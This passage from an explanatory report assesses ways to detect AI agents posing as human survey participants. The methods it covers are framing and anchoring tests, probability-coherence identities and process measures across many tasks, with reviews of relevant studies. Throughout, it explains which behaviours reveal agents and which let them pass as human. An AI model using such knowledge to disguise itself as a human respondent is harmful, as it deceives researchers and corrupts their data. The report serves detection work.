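Agents that play a role may also show an effect closer to the human one. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people answer classic framing and status quo problems in a chatbot conversation. They asked models to predict each participant's choices from demographic details and the earlier conversation. The predictions reproduced the pattern of human biases across the sample, and the GPT-4 family matched it more closely than GPT-5. A designer who measures the AI effect only in models that aren't playing a role may therefore misestimate it.

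### Finding the right human benchmark

Klein and colleagues found that the framing effect varied no more between their 36 samples than would be expected by chance. It was about the same online as in the laboratory, and in the United States as elsewhere. This suggests that a benchmark from one human sample can be used for another, provided the wording is the same.

Even modest differences between human samples can distort the formula's estimate, though. *Online panels in social science research* compared responses to the disease problem on MTurk and on Prime Panels, a service that recruits from many online panels. The framing effect was 32.7 points on MTurk and 26.6 among Prime Panels participants who had passed an initial screening test. The difference was not statistically significant, but if both figures were exact, a designer who used the MTurk result as the benchmark for Prime Panels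 would estimate that 19% of participants were AI when none were.

Inattentive people cause a similar error, because the formula counts anyone who clicks at random as an AI. Prime Panels participants who failed the screening test showed an effect of 22.5 points. Compared with those who passed, they would appear to be 15% AI. So p estimates how much of the human effect is missing, whatever the cause.

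To avoid these errors, researchers could measure the human effect in people on the same platform whose identity they have verified, and the AI effect by running current agents through a copy of the survey. The sample would have to be large. With a human effect of 26 points, no effect in AIs and 500 respondents per version, the margin of error for p is about plus or minus 23 percentage points. If the human effect were 22 points, as in the meta-analysis, reducing the margin to 5 percentage points would take about 15,000 respondents per version.

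Using several framing problems reduces the number of people needed. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave seven to Princeton students in a between-person design. In the five that asked for a choice, wording shifted the answers by 26 points on average, ranging from 18 (a vote between two political candidates) to 40 (the disease problem). If each respondent answered five such problems, with the version of each chosen at random, the margin of 23 points would shrink to about 10. This assumes that a person's answers to different problems are unrelated, and the gain is smaller to the extent that they are related.

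Anchoring has much larger effects on people. Klein and colleagues asked participants to estimate the height of Everest, the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Average estimates differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations between the high and low anchors. With an effect of 2 standard deviations and 500 respondents per version, the margin of error for p falls to about 6 percentage points, again assuming AIs ignore the anchor.

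However, the anchoring effect varied considerably between samples, perhaps because some groups knew more than others about Everest or Chicago. For Everest, the average effect across the 36 samples was 2.45 standard deviations and the median was 2.00. A designer who used the average as the benchmark for an all-human sample with the median effect would conclude that 18% of the participants were AI. The larger effect gives a more precise estimate, but that estimate will be wrong if the benchmark comes from people with different knowledge.

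### Scoring one person's anchored estimates

Psychologists often express the strength of anchoring as an index. It divides the difference between the median estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups by the difference between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. In a 1974 experiment, participants estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. The median estimates were 25 and 45 respectively, which gives an index of (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

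In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) chose anchors by first asking a calibration group for estimates without any anchor. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of these estimates and the high anchor at the 85th. New participants judged whether the true value was above or below one of the anchors, then gave their own estimate. Jacowitz and Kahneman could convert each new estimate into a percentile of the calibration group's estimates, which put answers about miles, people and babies on one scale.

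Putting estimates on a common scale lets the designer score a single respondent. Suppose each respondent answers ten questions, five with high anchors and five with low ones, and the designer expresses every estimate in standard deviations from the calibration group's average. A respondent's score is the average of the high-anchor estimates minus the average of the low-anchor ones. Assume that anchors shift people's estimates by 0.8 standard deviations but do not shift AIs' estimates, and that individual estimates vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

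The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.63. People average 0.8 and AIs average 0, so a natural cut-off is 0.4, which is halfway between them and only 0.63 standard deviations from either. About 26% of people score below the cut-off and are flagged as AIs, and about 26% of AIs score above it and pass as people. A flagged result is 2.8 times as probable from an AI as from a person, and the AUC is about 0.81. Getting both error rates down to 5% would take 68 questions.

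Stronger anchoring would help more than a longer questionnaire. Ten questions would give an error rate of about 18% with the smallest of Klein and colleagues' four effects (1.17) and about 3% with the largest (2.42). Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, found a lower average effect of 0.70 in 41 studies, which would put the error rate at 29%. Klein and colleagues used anchors that were clearly too high or too low, which may explain part of the difference.

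The same analysis, which covered 9,825 people, found that a person's susceptibility on one anchoring question only weakly predicts their susceptibility on another, with an average correlation of about 0.13. Some studies reported much higher correlations, but most of the susceptibility scores in those studies mainly reflected a tendency to give large or small numbers. If every anchor is high, for example, someone who always guesses high will seem highly susceptible. Röseler and colleagues therefore advise giving each person both high and low anchors, as in the ten-question test.

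The low correlation does not rule out detection. If anchors affected everyone equally, the correlation would be low because people would not differ consistently from one another, but they could still differ as a group from AIs, and extra questions would reveal that difference. Lasting differences between people would make detection harder. If true susceptibility averaged 0.8 across people with a standard deviation of 0.4, 16% of them would remain below the cut-off however many questions they answered. Existing measures are too noisy to show how large these differences are.

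The calculation also assumes that AIs' estimates vary as much as people's. If an AI knows all ten answers, its estimates will vary far less and its score will stay close to zero. If every AI scored within 0.1 of zero, the designer could flag only scores in that range, which would catch all the AIs and about 6% of people. But this would largely test knowledge. It would also flag people who looked up the answers, and it would miss AIs that follow the anchor, as some models do.

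### Showing one person both versions of a framing problem

The obvious way to test an individual for framing is to show them both versions of the same problem and see whether their choice changes. With a single problem, most errors come from people who don't make the expected switch. In the meta-analysis, an average of 63% chose the certain option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording. Since only 59% take the gamble under loss wording, at most 59% can switch to it from the certain option. If nobody switches in the other direction, only 22% switch from the certain option to the gamble. A rule that flags everyone who fails to switch would therefore flag between 41% and 78% of people, even if seeing one version didn't influence the answer to the other.

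In practice, people may notice that the two versions describe the same outcomes and make their answers agree. LeBoeuf and Shafir used a questionnaire to measure how much participants enjoy thinking. Those who scored high were as susceptible as anyone else to the first version they saw, but were more consistent across the two versions. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* notes that studies linking higher cognitive capacity to weaker framing have always shown people both versions. The people wrongly flagged as AIs by a test that shows both versions will therefore tend to be the more thoughtful ones.

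Researchers often put other questions or a delay between the versions of a question to hide the connection. *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018) tested these precautions in three experiments. Framing effects were measurable without any of them, and there was no convincing evidence that they made the test more sensitive. Noticing the connection evidently does not remove the effect from a group, but individuals who notice it and correct themselves could still be mistaken for AIs.

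Another option is to use a different story for each version. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, gave each participant one gain problem and one loss problem, one about a disease and the other about business. The 259 certified public accountants in the study still showed a framing effect, as did the 648 students. Students who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test showed more framing. This design may therefore be fairer to careful and numerate people. But switching between safe and risky choices is no longer a contradiction, since a person can reasonably take risks with money and avoid them with lives.

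Several pairs of problems give a finer score than one pair. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* used four problems, each in a gain and a loss version, about a disease, a tax rise, the sale of an apartment and food poisoning. The 163 students rated their preference from 1 (definitely the certain option) to 6 (definitely the gamble). Each person's score is the average difference between their loss and gain ratings, and the same reasoning about cut-offs applies as for anchoring.

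One of Tversky and Kahneman's lesser-known problems can reveal an inconsistency without repeating anything. It asks for two decisions at once:

- Choose between A, a certain gain of $240, and B, a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- Choose between C, a certain loss of $750, and D, a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Of 150 participants, 73% chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. A and D together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined gambles to another group of 86, everyone picked the better one.

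Choosing both B and C is a useful signal for detection because few people do it. A test that flagged only respondents who chose that pair would have wrongly flagged about 3% of these participants. If 30% of AIs chose it, an AI would be ten times as likely as a person to give that answer. The 30% is hypothetical, so a designer would first have to measure how often current agents choose the pair. The human rate also needs a new measurement, because it comes from a small group of students more than forty years ago.

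### Familiar questions and order effects

Famous problems are risky because models' training data probably includes them, along with the textbook explanation. A model that recognises the disease problem might give the consistent answer or the one people are known to give, so its response would be weak evidence of how it would behave on a new problem. *Online panels in social science research* reports that about 25% of MTurk workers had also seen the disease problem before, compared with 6.9% of Prime Panels participants who passed the screening. However, the framing effect was no smaller among those who had seen it.

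Writing a new problem seems to weaken the framing effect in people only slightly. DeKay and colleagues varied the subject (human lives, animals, crops or money), the amounts, the probabilities and the layout, and the effect persisted through almost all of these changes. But a rewrite can accidentally remove the effect. Kühberger describes an experiment by Druckman in which the framing effect disappeared when the certain option stated both outcomes, that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. If a test designer added the second outcome for clarity, human participants would not show the bias either and would look like AIs.

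The position of a question within a survey may matter less. Klein and colleagues presented their experiments in random order and found that position did not change any of the effects. But Pilli and Nallur found that a mentally demanding conversation just before the decision could strengthen people's biases, so the human benchmark should come from a survey that is about equally tiring. When one person sees both versions of a problem, the designer should also randomise which comes first. The second version cannot have influenced the first answers, so the designer can treat those answers as an ordinary between-person experiment and use them to estimate the share of AI in the sample.

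None of these studies tested either procedure on a live survey that contained a known number of AI agents. Moss and Litman's study cannot show how well anchoring detects AI, because they concluded that their suspicious workers were people. The error rates above are calculated from assumed effects. To measure the real rates, researchers would have to place their own AI agents among verified human participants and count how many of each the test flags.

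## Testing with probability judgments

Someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 40% and the chance of rain with strong wind at 50% has made an error. A researcher can see the error from the two answers, without knowing the forecast or anyone else's estimates. Probability judgments are better suited than framing or anchoring to testing individuals, because the test doesn't need a second version of the question or a second group of participants.

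### The Linda problem

The best-known example of such a conflict is the conjunction fallacy. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reports that more than 80% of participants in some versions of the experiment still ranked it higher.

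The error rate depends heavily on the wording. It drops to 20–40% when the question asks how many in a group of women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, and to 10–50% when people place bets or when the options rule out misreadings of "and". *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) notes that experts and statistically sophisticated people also commit the fallacy.

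The conjunction fallacy is most common when one event is unlikely, the other is likely, and the unlikely one seldom happens without the other. For example, thunder seldom occurs without cloud, so "thundery and cloudy" is almost as probable as "thundery", and a small error in either estimate can reverse their order.

Like the disease problem, the Linda problem is too well known to use in a detection test. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 committed the fallacy in 18 of 20 trials of a similar problem, compared with 10 of 20 people. Later models may recognise the puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes an altered version in which the description says Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether this is more probable than her being a bank teller. The answer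 is obvious, but the paper presents the solution from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, as an example of "reasoning delirium".

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found an even sharper contrast in Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original version of a conjunction task and wrongly in all 500 runs of an edited version, although the same rule gave the answer to both. A designer should therefore write new problems and try several on each model, because the result for one problem may not carry over to another.

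### Probability identities

A conjunction problem shows only whether two estimates are in the wrong order. Costello and Watts used a finer measure. They added and subtracted several of a person's estimates in combinations that must equal zero if the estimates follow the rules of probability. For example, the chance of a cold and windy day, plus the chance of a cold day without wind, minus the chance of a cold day, must equal zero.

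In the second experiment, students estimated the chances of weather events in Ireland on a scale from 0 to 100. The events formed nine pairs, such as cold and windy. The analysis covered 66 students.

| Combination of estimates (zero if coherent) | Average in people, in points |
|---|---|
| X: A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | −4 |
| Y: A + (B and not A) − B − (A and not B) | 4 |
| Z1: A + (B and not A) − (A or B) | 25 |
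| Z2: B + (A and not B) − (A or B) | 23 |
| Z3: (A and not B) + (A and B) − A | 27 |
| Z4: (B and not A) + (A and B) − B | 26 |
| Z5: (A and not B) + (B and not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 49 |
| Z6: (A and not B) + (B and not A) + 2 × (A and B) − A − B | 53 |

People's errors were larger when a combination added more estimates than it subtracted. X and Y, which add as many as they subtract, came out close to zero. In an earlier experiment with 83 people, X averaged 0.7. The combinations with one more added estimate than subtracted were about 25 points too high, and those with two more were about 50 points too high. Yet the same students committed the conjunction fallacy in 46% of cases and the disjunction fallacy in 40%. The disjunction fallacy means judging "A or B" to be less likely than A alone or less likely than B alone.

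A test that measured only total error would miss this pattern and could not distinguish typical human errors from those of a model that errs differently.

### Why the errors cancel in some sums

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the pattern by supposing that people remember or imagine a small number of cases. Someone judging the chance of a cold day brings N days to mind, of which k are cold. A handful of cases is weak evidence, so the person moderates the result, as if adding b imaginary cold days and b imaginary days that are not cold:

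estimate = (k + b) / (N + 2b).

This pulls estimates towards 50%. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* uses this effect to explain why people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

Suppose N = 10 and b = 1, and that the true probabilities are 0.2 for "A and B", 0.3 for "A and not B" and 0.5 for A. On average k is N times the true probability, so the expected estimates are

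- A and B: (2 + 1)/12 = 0.25
- A and not B: (3 + 1)/12 = 0.33
- A: (5 + 1)/12 = 0.50.

The first two add up to 0.583, which exceeds the estimate for A by 0.083. This excess is b/(N + 2b), whatever the true probabilities are. Each added estimate raises the total by that amount, and each subtracted estimate lowers it by the same amount. If the probability of B is 0.4 and that of "A or B" is therefore 0.7, X is 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.25 − 0.67 = 0.

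The excess of about 25 points in the students' answers would require N to equal 2b, for example two remembered days with b = 1. With those values, a person could give only three answers (25%, 50% and 75%), so the formula describes the pattern of errors better than it describes how people produce each number. Costello and Watts attribute the same pattern to random errors of memory. The two theories predict the same averages for single events and for combinations with "and" or "or", so a test designer need not choose between them for those questions. Their predictions differ for conditional questions, such as how likely ice is if there is frost.

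The sampler also predicts how much answers to a repeated question vary. With N = 10 and b = 1, repeated estimates have a standard deviation of about 13 points for an event with a true probability of 50%, and about 8 points for one at 10%. Plotting the variation against the average estimate gives an inverted U, which researchers also find in people.

People differ consistently in how noisy their probability judgments are, which helps when testing individuals. Costello and Watts calculated a separate noise score for each student from each of the combinations Z1 to Z6. The six scores had an average correlation of 0.79, compared with about 0.13 for susceptibility to anchoring. This comparison favors probability judgments, because each noise score was averaged over nine pairs of events and the six combinations share many of the same probability estimates.

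### How coherent the models are

Until recently, models showed much the same pattern as people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of weather and political events. All four made larger errors on combinations that add more estimates than they subtract, and all four produced the inverted U when they answered the same question five times. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent. A test that used these identities to look for missing biases would have worked poorly on these models.

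GPT-5 behaved quite differently, including by making conjunction errors less often. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared it with 553 Americans who had each made 78 judgments about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win in 2020. The researchers gave the model each participant's age, gender, education and home state, and used its default reasoning setting.

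| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" judged likelier than A or than B | 58.5% of judgments | 18.8% |
| "A and B" judged likelier than both A and B | About 22% | About 0.1% |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average error when two opposite outcomes should add up to 100% | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average error when four exclusive outcomes should add up to 100% | 125 points | 0.1 points |

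On average, people did worse than someone who answered 50% to each of the four exclusive outcomes, which would be wrong by 100 points. The double conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more likely than either event alone, is also a promising signal because GPT-5 almost never committed it.

These figures suggest that a short test could separate people from a model like GPT-5. Suppose a respondent judges the probability of two events of one kind, five of another and all ten conjunctions between them, for a total of 17 questions. Assume that each conjunction independently has a 58.5% chance of producing a fallacy in people and an 18.8% chance in AIs. A rule that flags anyone with three or fewer fallacies as an AI would catch about 90% of the AIs and wrongly flag about 7% of people. The ten-question anchoring test misclassified 26% of each group.

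Newer models vary more than the GPT-5 result might suggest. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven of them follow the law of total probability. One task gives a news source's track record and asks how likely its latest claim is to be true. The answer should match the probability calculated from the model's separate estimates of how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful and if it is careless. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so no model could see its earlier answers.

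GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed coherence by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much less consistent, with average gaps equivalent to about 20 and 16 points for probabilities near 50% on the hardest problems, which described the evidence in words and required the model to combine several claims. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent when a problem stated every number and required only calculation. Identity questions in a survey should therefore ask for judgments without supplying figures.

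Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and was no more coherent. Models were also no more consistent when they reasoned for longer on one wording of a question than on another. Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* compared conjunction questions asked separately and together, and found almost identical results for the low and high reasoning settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

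Switching reasoning off altogether may matter more, although the evidence comes from one fairly small model. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning off, how likely a label was to apply to a text and how likely it was not to apply. The two probabilities should sum to 100%, but the sum was off by 12.2 points on average. Only 11.9% of pairs were off by more than 10 points, but those errors were large. Potash found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was nearly exact on most problems and consistently wrong on a few.

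Average error can hide this difference between people and models. Two respondents may have the same average error even though one is almost always slightly wrong and the other is exactly right except for a few large errors. A test should therefore also count how often a respondent's estimates are exactly consistent with each other.

### Building the test

The following procedure adapts the weather experiments to a survey.

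1. Write at least four new pairs of everyday events, each with one likely and one fairly unlikely event. Avoid facts that people can look up.
2. For each pair, ask for the chance of A, B, "A and B", "A or B" and "A and not B", on a scale from 0 to 100. These five estimates give X, Z2 and Z3.
3. Shuffle the questions, show one per page, and scatter them among unrelated questions.
4. Repeat about eight of them later in the survey.
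5. For each respondent, calculate the average of each identity, the share of identities that equal exactly zero, and the variation between repeated answers.
6. Set the cut-offs using verified people and current AI agents that have taken the same survey.

Four pairs and eight repeats make 28 questions. Participants in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues answered 120 or 180 questions in about half an hour, so 28 would take five to seven minutes.

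Events that mean nearly the same thing are unsuitable. Zhu and colleagues used "icy" and "frosty" in one experiment, and participants may have read "icy or frosty" as two names for the same weather. Questions should also avoid negative words, because phrases like "not unlikely" are easy to misread, and they shouldn't list examples. *The samplr package*, which describes software for simulating models of this kind, notes that people give lower probabilities when a question mentions unlikely examples than when it mentions likely ones. The basic sampler does not reproduce that effect, according to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, so a simulation using it would give the wrong human benchmark for such questions.

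The scores should distinguish AIs from inattentive people as well as from careful ones:

| Respondent | X | Z2 and Z3 | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | Near 0 on average, but widely scattered | About 25 points | Vary, most of all near 50% |
| Coherent AI | Close to 0 each time | Close to 0 each time | Likely to vary little |
| Person who always answers 50% | Exactly 0 | Exactly 50 points | Never vary |
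| Person who clicks at random | Near 0 on average, with about twice the usual scatter | About 50 points | Vary greatly at every level |

X alone can't separate these respondents, since all four average about zero on it. Most of the separation comes from Z2 and Z3. A rule that flags only scores near zero on both would not flag random clickers, though many missing-bias tests would. It would also miss an AI that answered 50% to everything, but the lack of variation would show that the respondent was either an AI or a person who wasn't trying.

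### Rounding, memory and arithmetic

About 55% of the answers in the weather experiments were multiples of 5. When Costello and Watts added rounding to a simulation, the distribution of X hardly changed, so rounding has little effect on the average scores, but it does affect exact matches. If a typical person's Z3 values follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Costello and Watts observed, and the person rounds every answer to the nearest 5, about 5% of the values will be exactly zero by chance. Four exact zeros in four pairs would be extremely unlikely without calculation or memory.

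Rounding can also hide variation between repeated answers. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone whose estimates range from 65 to 70 but who always types 70. Identical repeats are therefore weak evidence of an AI. Language models also tend to state round probabilities, so round numbers are not evidence of a person.

People and AIs both look more coherent when they remember their earlier answers. A participant who remembers answering 60 for "cold" and 20 for "cold and windy" can work out that "cold and not windy" should be 40. Memory may also explain part of GPT-5's near-perfect score on opposite outcomes. Imannezhad and colleagues asked the six single-event questions first and showed the model its seven most recent questions and answers, so its estimate for Trump in a state was still visible when it gave its estimate for Biden.

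Scattering the questions makes it harder for people to remember their answers, but an agent whose software keeps earlier pages can still look them up. Access to earlier answers may make little difference for the strongest models, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were coherent even in Potash's separate conversations. The effect was also small in Jhang's comparison, where asking about the parts and the conjunction in separate conversations raised the conjunction's estimated probability, relative to that of its less likely part, by only 2.3 to 3.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

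Numerate people are the main source of false positives. Some will notice that the questions are related and calculate their answers. Others will know the conjunction rule, although knowing it does not always remove the bias. Costello and Watts quote a participant in a betting experiment who knew that the single event was always the right choice but still felt drawn to the pair of events.

The 7% false-positive rate calculated above assumes that everyone is equally prone to the fallacy. Suppose instead that a fifth of people commit it in only 30% of conjunctions and everyone else in about 66%, which leaves the overall average unchanged. The same rule would then wrongly flag about 15% of all participants, including 65% of the less prone group. The false-positive rate could be even higher in a sample of statisticians or professional forecasters.

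## Measuring how participants behave during an experiment

Framing, anchoring and probability tests all rely on participants' answers. In an experiment with many trials, software can also record which option a participant tries first, how long each response takes and what the participant does after a mistake. Process measures summarise these records to describe how the participant did the task, whereas performance measures such as accuracy describe how well they did it.

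An agent can match people's performance and still work differently, as when Horowitz and Plonsky's models matched people's total choices but not their round-by-round choices. Process measures also suit tests of individuals, because a session with many trials gives each participant a score. These measures only require agents to behave differently from people, not more rationally.

### Three examples

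Suppose a participant repeatedly chooses between two options that sometimes pay. The lose-shift rate is the share of losses after which the participant switches to the other option on the next trial. Someone who loses 20 times and switches after 12 of those losses has a rate of 60%.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 on a 100-round game of this kind, in which both options paid about a quarter of the time. At their least random settings, the models switched options after only 3% to 9% of losses. The 32 people in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) switched after 96% of unrewarded choices, but they played a different game. One option always paid and the other never did, until the two swapped, so a single loss proved that it was time to switch.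 A loss gives a player little reason to switch when both options pay a quarter of the time, so the gap between these figures is weak evidence of a difference between people and models.

A designer therefore has to give people and agents the same game, preferably in the same setting. *An Online Cross-Sectional Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) Positive Valence Assessment Study* compared people who played two such games online with people who played them in a laboratory. The online group was less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded, although the other measures from the games did not differ significantly. A human benchmark from a laboratory could therefore make ordinary online participants look unusual.

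People also tend to slow down after making a mistake. To measure this, researchers subtract a participant's average response time after correct answers from the average after errors. The difference can't be calculated for an agent that makes no errors, and it is very noisy in a short task. With ten trials and 90% accuracy, for example, the average after errors is based on a single response.

People who memorise a list recall its beginning and end better than its middle. There is no reason to expect the same pattern from an agent that can still read the list, as Hou and colleagues' models could. But if people have to do something else for even a few seconds before recalling the list, they lose the advantage for its end, so a test that looked for that advantage would wrongly flag them as AIs.

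Learning speed can also serve as a process measure. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) had people and models play repeatedly against simple programmed opponents. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 approached the best possible win rate sooner than people did. People eventually reached a similar rate, so a researcher who looked only at the final rounds would miss the difference.

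### Thirty short tasks

*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compares process measures with performance across 30 tasks. Most were classic tests of memory, perception, planning or decision-making, and the set also included image CAPTCHAs. Each task had at most ten trials and took less than a minute. The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific and kept data from 97. They also collected 50 agent runs each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

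The agents performed about as well as people on 13 of the tasks, with a median difference of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 1.29 on the other 17. Many of the tasks where agents did worse showed continuous movement, which is hard to follow from a series of screenshots. Rmus and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as models get better at processing video.

People and agents often behaved differently even when they performed equally well. In the CAPTCHAs, they were equally good at selecting the right images but clicked on them in different patterns. For example, they differed in how often they moved to another row or column between clicks.

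For each task, the researchers trained a random forest to tell people from agents. A random forest is a set of decision trees that each sort sessions using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lose-shift rate is above 40%. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability that a session came from a person. Each forest had 200 trees, each at most five questions deep, with weights to offset the unequal numbers of people and agents.

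A classifier can look better than it is if researchers test it on the sessions it learned from. Rmus and colleagues avoided this with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the sessions into five parts, trained the forest on four of them and tested it on the fifth, then repeated the procedure until each part had served once as the test. These were the average AUCs:

| Tasks | Process measures | Performance alone |
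|---|---|---|
| 13 on which agents matched people | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 17 on which they did not | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The performance classifier's AUC of 0.55 is largely a result of how the researchers picked the 13 tasks. They counted performance as matched when a Mann–Whitney test found no significant difference between people and agents. That test uses the same quantity as the AUC, so performance was bound to distinguish the two groups poorly on those tasks. The process classifier also used several measures, while the performance classifier used one. Still, the process classifier's AUC of 0.88 shows that the way participants did the tasks separated people from agents even when their scores didn't.

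An AUC of 0.88 is too low to reliably tell whether a participant is a person or an agent from a single task. If the classifier's scores for people and agents follow bell curves with equal spread, a cut-off halfway between the two averages misclassifies about 20% of each group. A stricter cut-off that wrongly flags only 5% of people catches about half of the agents.

Combining tasks should help, but perhaps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, five tasks would cut the error rate from 20% to about 3%, and Rmus and colleagues found that measures from different tasks were mostly weakly correlated. But a classifier that combined three tasks reached an AUC of only 0.89, whereas three independent tasks at 0.88 each would give about 0.98. The comparison is imperfect because this classifier also had to recognise five open-weight models. It classified as human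 7.6% of GPT-5's runs, none of Gemini's or Claude's, and 18.4% of those by Llama 3.3 70B, one of the open-weight models.

The three tasks also show why a test needs more than one task. In the Iowa Gambling Task, participants choose repeatedly from four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, they work out a hidden card-matching rule that changes without warning. In the Information Sampling Task, they turn over numbered tiles before deciding which of two rows has the higher average. The table shows how far each agent's behavior is from people's, measured as the average Cohen's d across a task's process measures.

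| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Gambling Task | 1.91 | 0.56 | 3.32 |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Task | 1.91 | 1.38 | 0.48 |
| Information Sampling Task | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.15 |

Each agent behaved fairly similarly to people on a different task, so a survey that used only the tile task would probably miss GPT-5, and one that used only the card-sorting task would probably miss Claude.

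Some of these distances may come from the set-up. In the tile task, people read that they would lose points for each tile they turned over, but the agents' prompt didn't mention this penalty. In a visual memory test, the agents received the picture together with the question about it, so they didn't have to remember anything. A covert agent that reads the participants' own instructions and sees each page only once might behave differently.

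In the cross-validation, runs of all three agents appeared in both the training and the test data. The results therefore show that the classifier can recognise new sessions from models it was trained on, but not that it would recognise a new model, and Rmus and colleagues found that models trained to imitate human choices passed far more often. The human benchmark is also narrow, with 97 people from one platform. Older people, or people using a phone, might click and respond quite differently.

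Three of the paper's four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that develops ways to verify that internet users are human, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The company's own account of the study, Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, does caution that success against off-the-shelf agents establishes only a gap between humans and current AI.

### Ten experiments in a browser

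*CogArena* had agents complete ten whole experiments of 16 to 200 trials each. It ran four inexpensive models (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5.4 nano) ten times on each experiment, for a total of 400 sessions. Browser-Use software operated the browser in every session.

Each experiment had a few signatures, which are effects it reliably produces in people, for a total of 39. A session reproduced a signature if it showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as in people. The researchers classed 33 signatures as capacities. For example, people gathering food from patches stay longer in each one when the next is harder to reach, as they should. The other six were biases: four preferences about whom a car should spare in moral dilemmas, a tendency to repay cooperation and defection in kind, and a preference for whichever gamble pays more on average.

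In *CogArena*, agents in sessions with enough data reproduced 66% of the bias signatures that could be tested and only 31% of the capacity signatures. A test that looks for missing biases needs the opposite pattern. *CogArena* concludes that checking for the usual human preferences cannot distinguish agents from people.

The totals hide large differences between signatures. These are the counts for some of them, across all sessions in which a test was possible:

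| Signature | Type | Sessions that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the larger group | Bias | 20 of 20 |
| Saves humans over pets | Bias | 14 of 21 |
| Saves the young over the elderly | Bias | 12 of 20 |
| Saves people who are obeying the law over those who are not | Bias | 3 of 17 |
| Chooses the gamble that pays more on average | Bias | 18 of 35 |
| Cooperates after the other player has cooperated | Capacity | 12 of 12 |
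| Tells phishing emails from genuine ones | Capacity | 36 of 40 |
| Recalls the start of a list better than the middle | Capacity | 2 of 30 |
| Recognises images seen earlier | Capacity | 0 of 25 |
| Stays longer in a patch when travel is costly | Capacity | 0 of 32 |

The researchers' conclusion is well supported for preferences such as saving the larger group, but it doesn't extend to every bias. None of the six bias signatures is an error of judgment like the conjunction fallacy, which GPT-5 committed far less often than people. Almost all the evidence on biases comes from two experiments, the moral dilemmas and the gambles, because only one session had enough data to test whether the agent repaid the other player in kind. In an appendix, *CogArena* is more favourable to bias signatures, arguing that a bias people reliably show can separate them from agents, whether or not it is rational.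 That is true if agents lack the bias, but most agents in this study had the preferences being tested.

The count for the legal preference may be low because each session had only six trials testing it. Detecting a preference as strong as people's would take about fifty trials.

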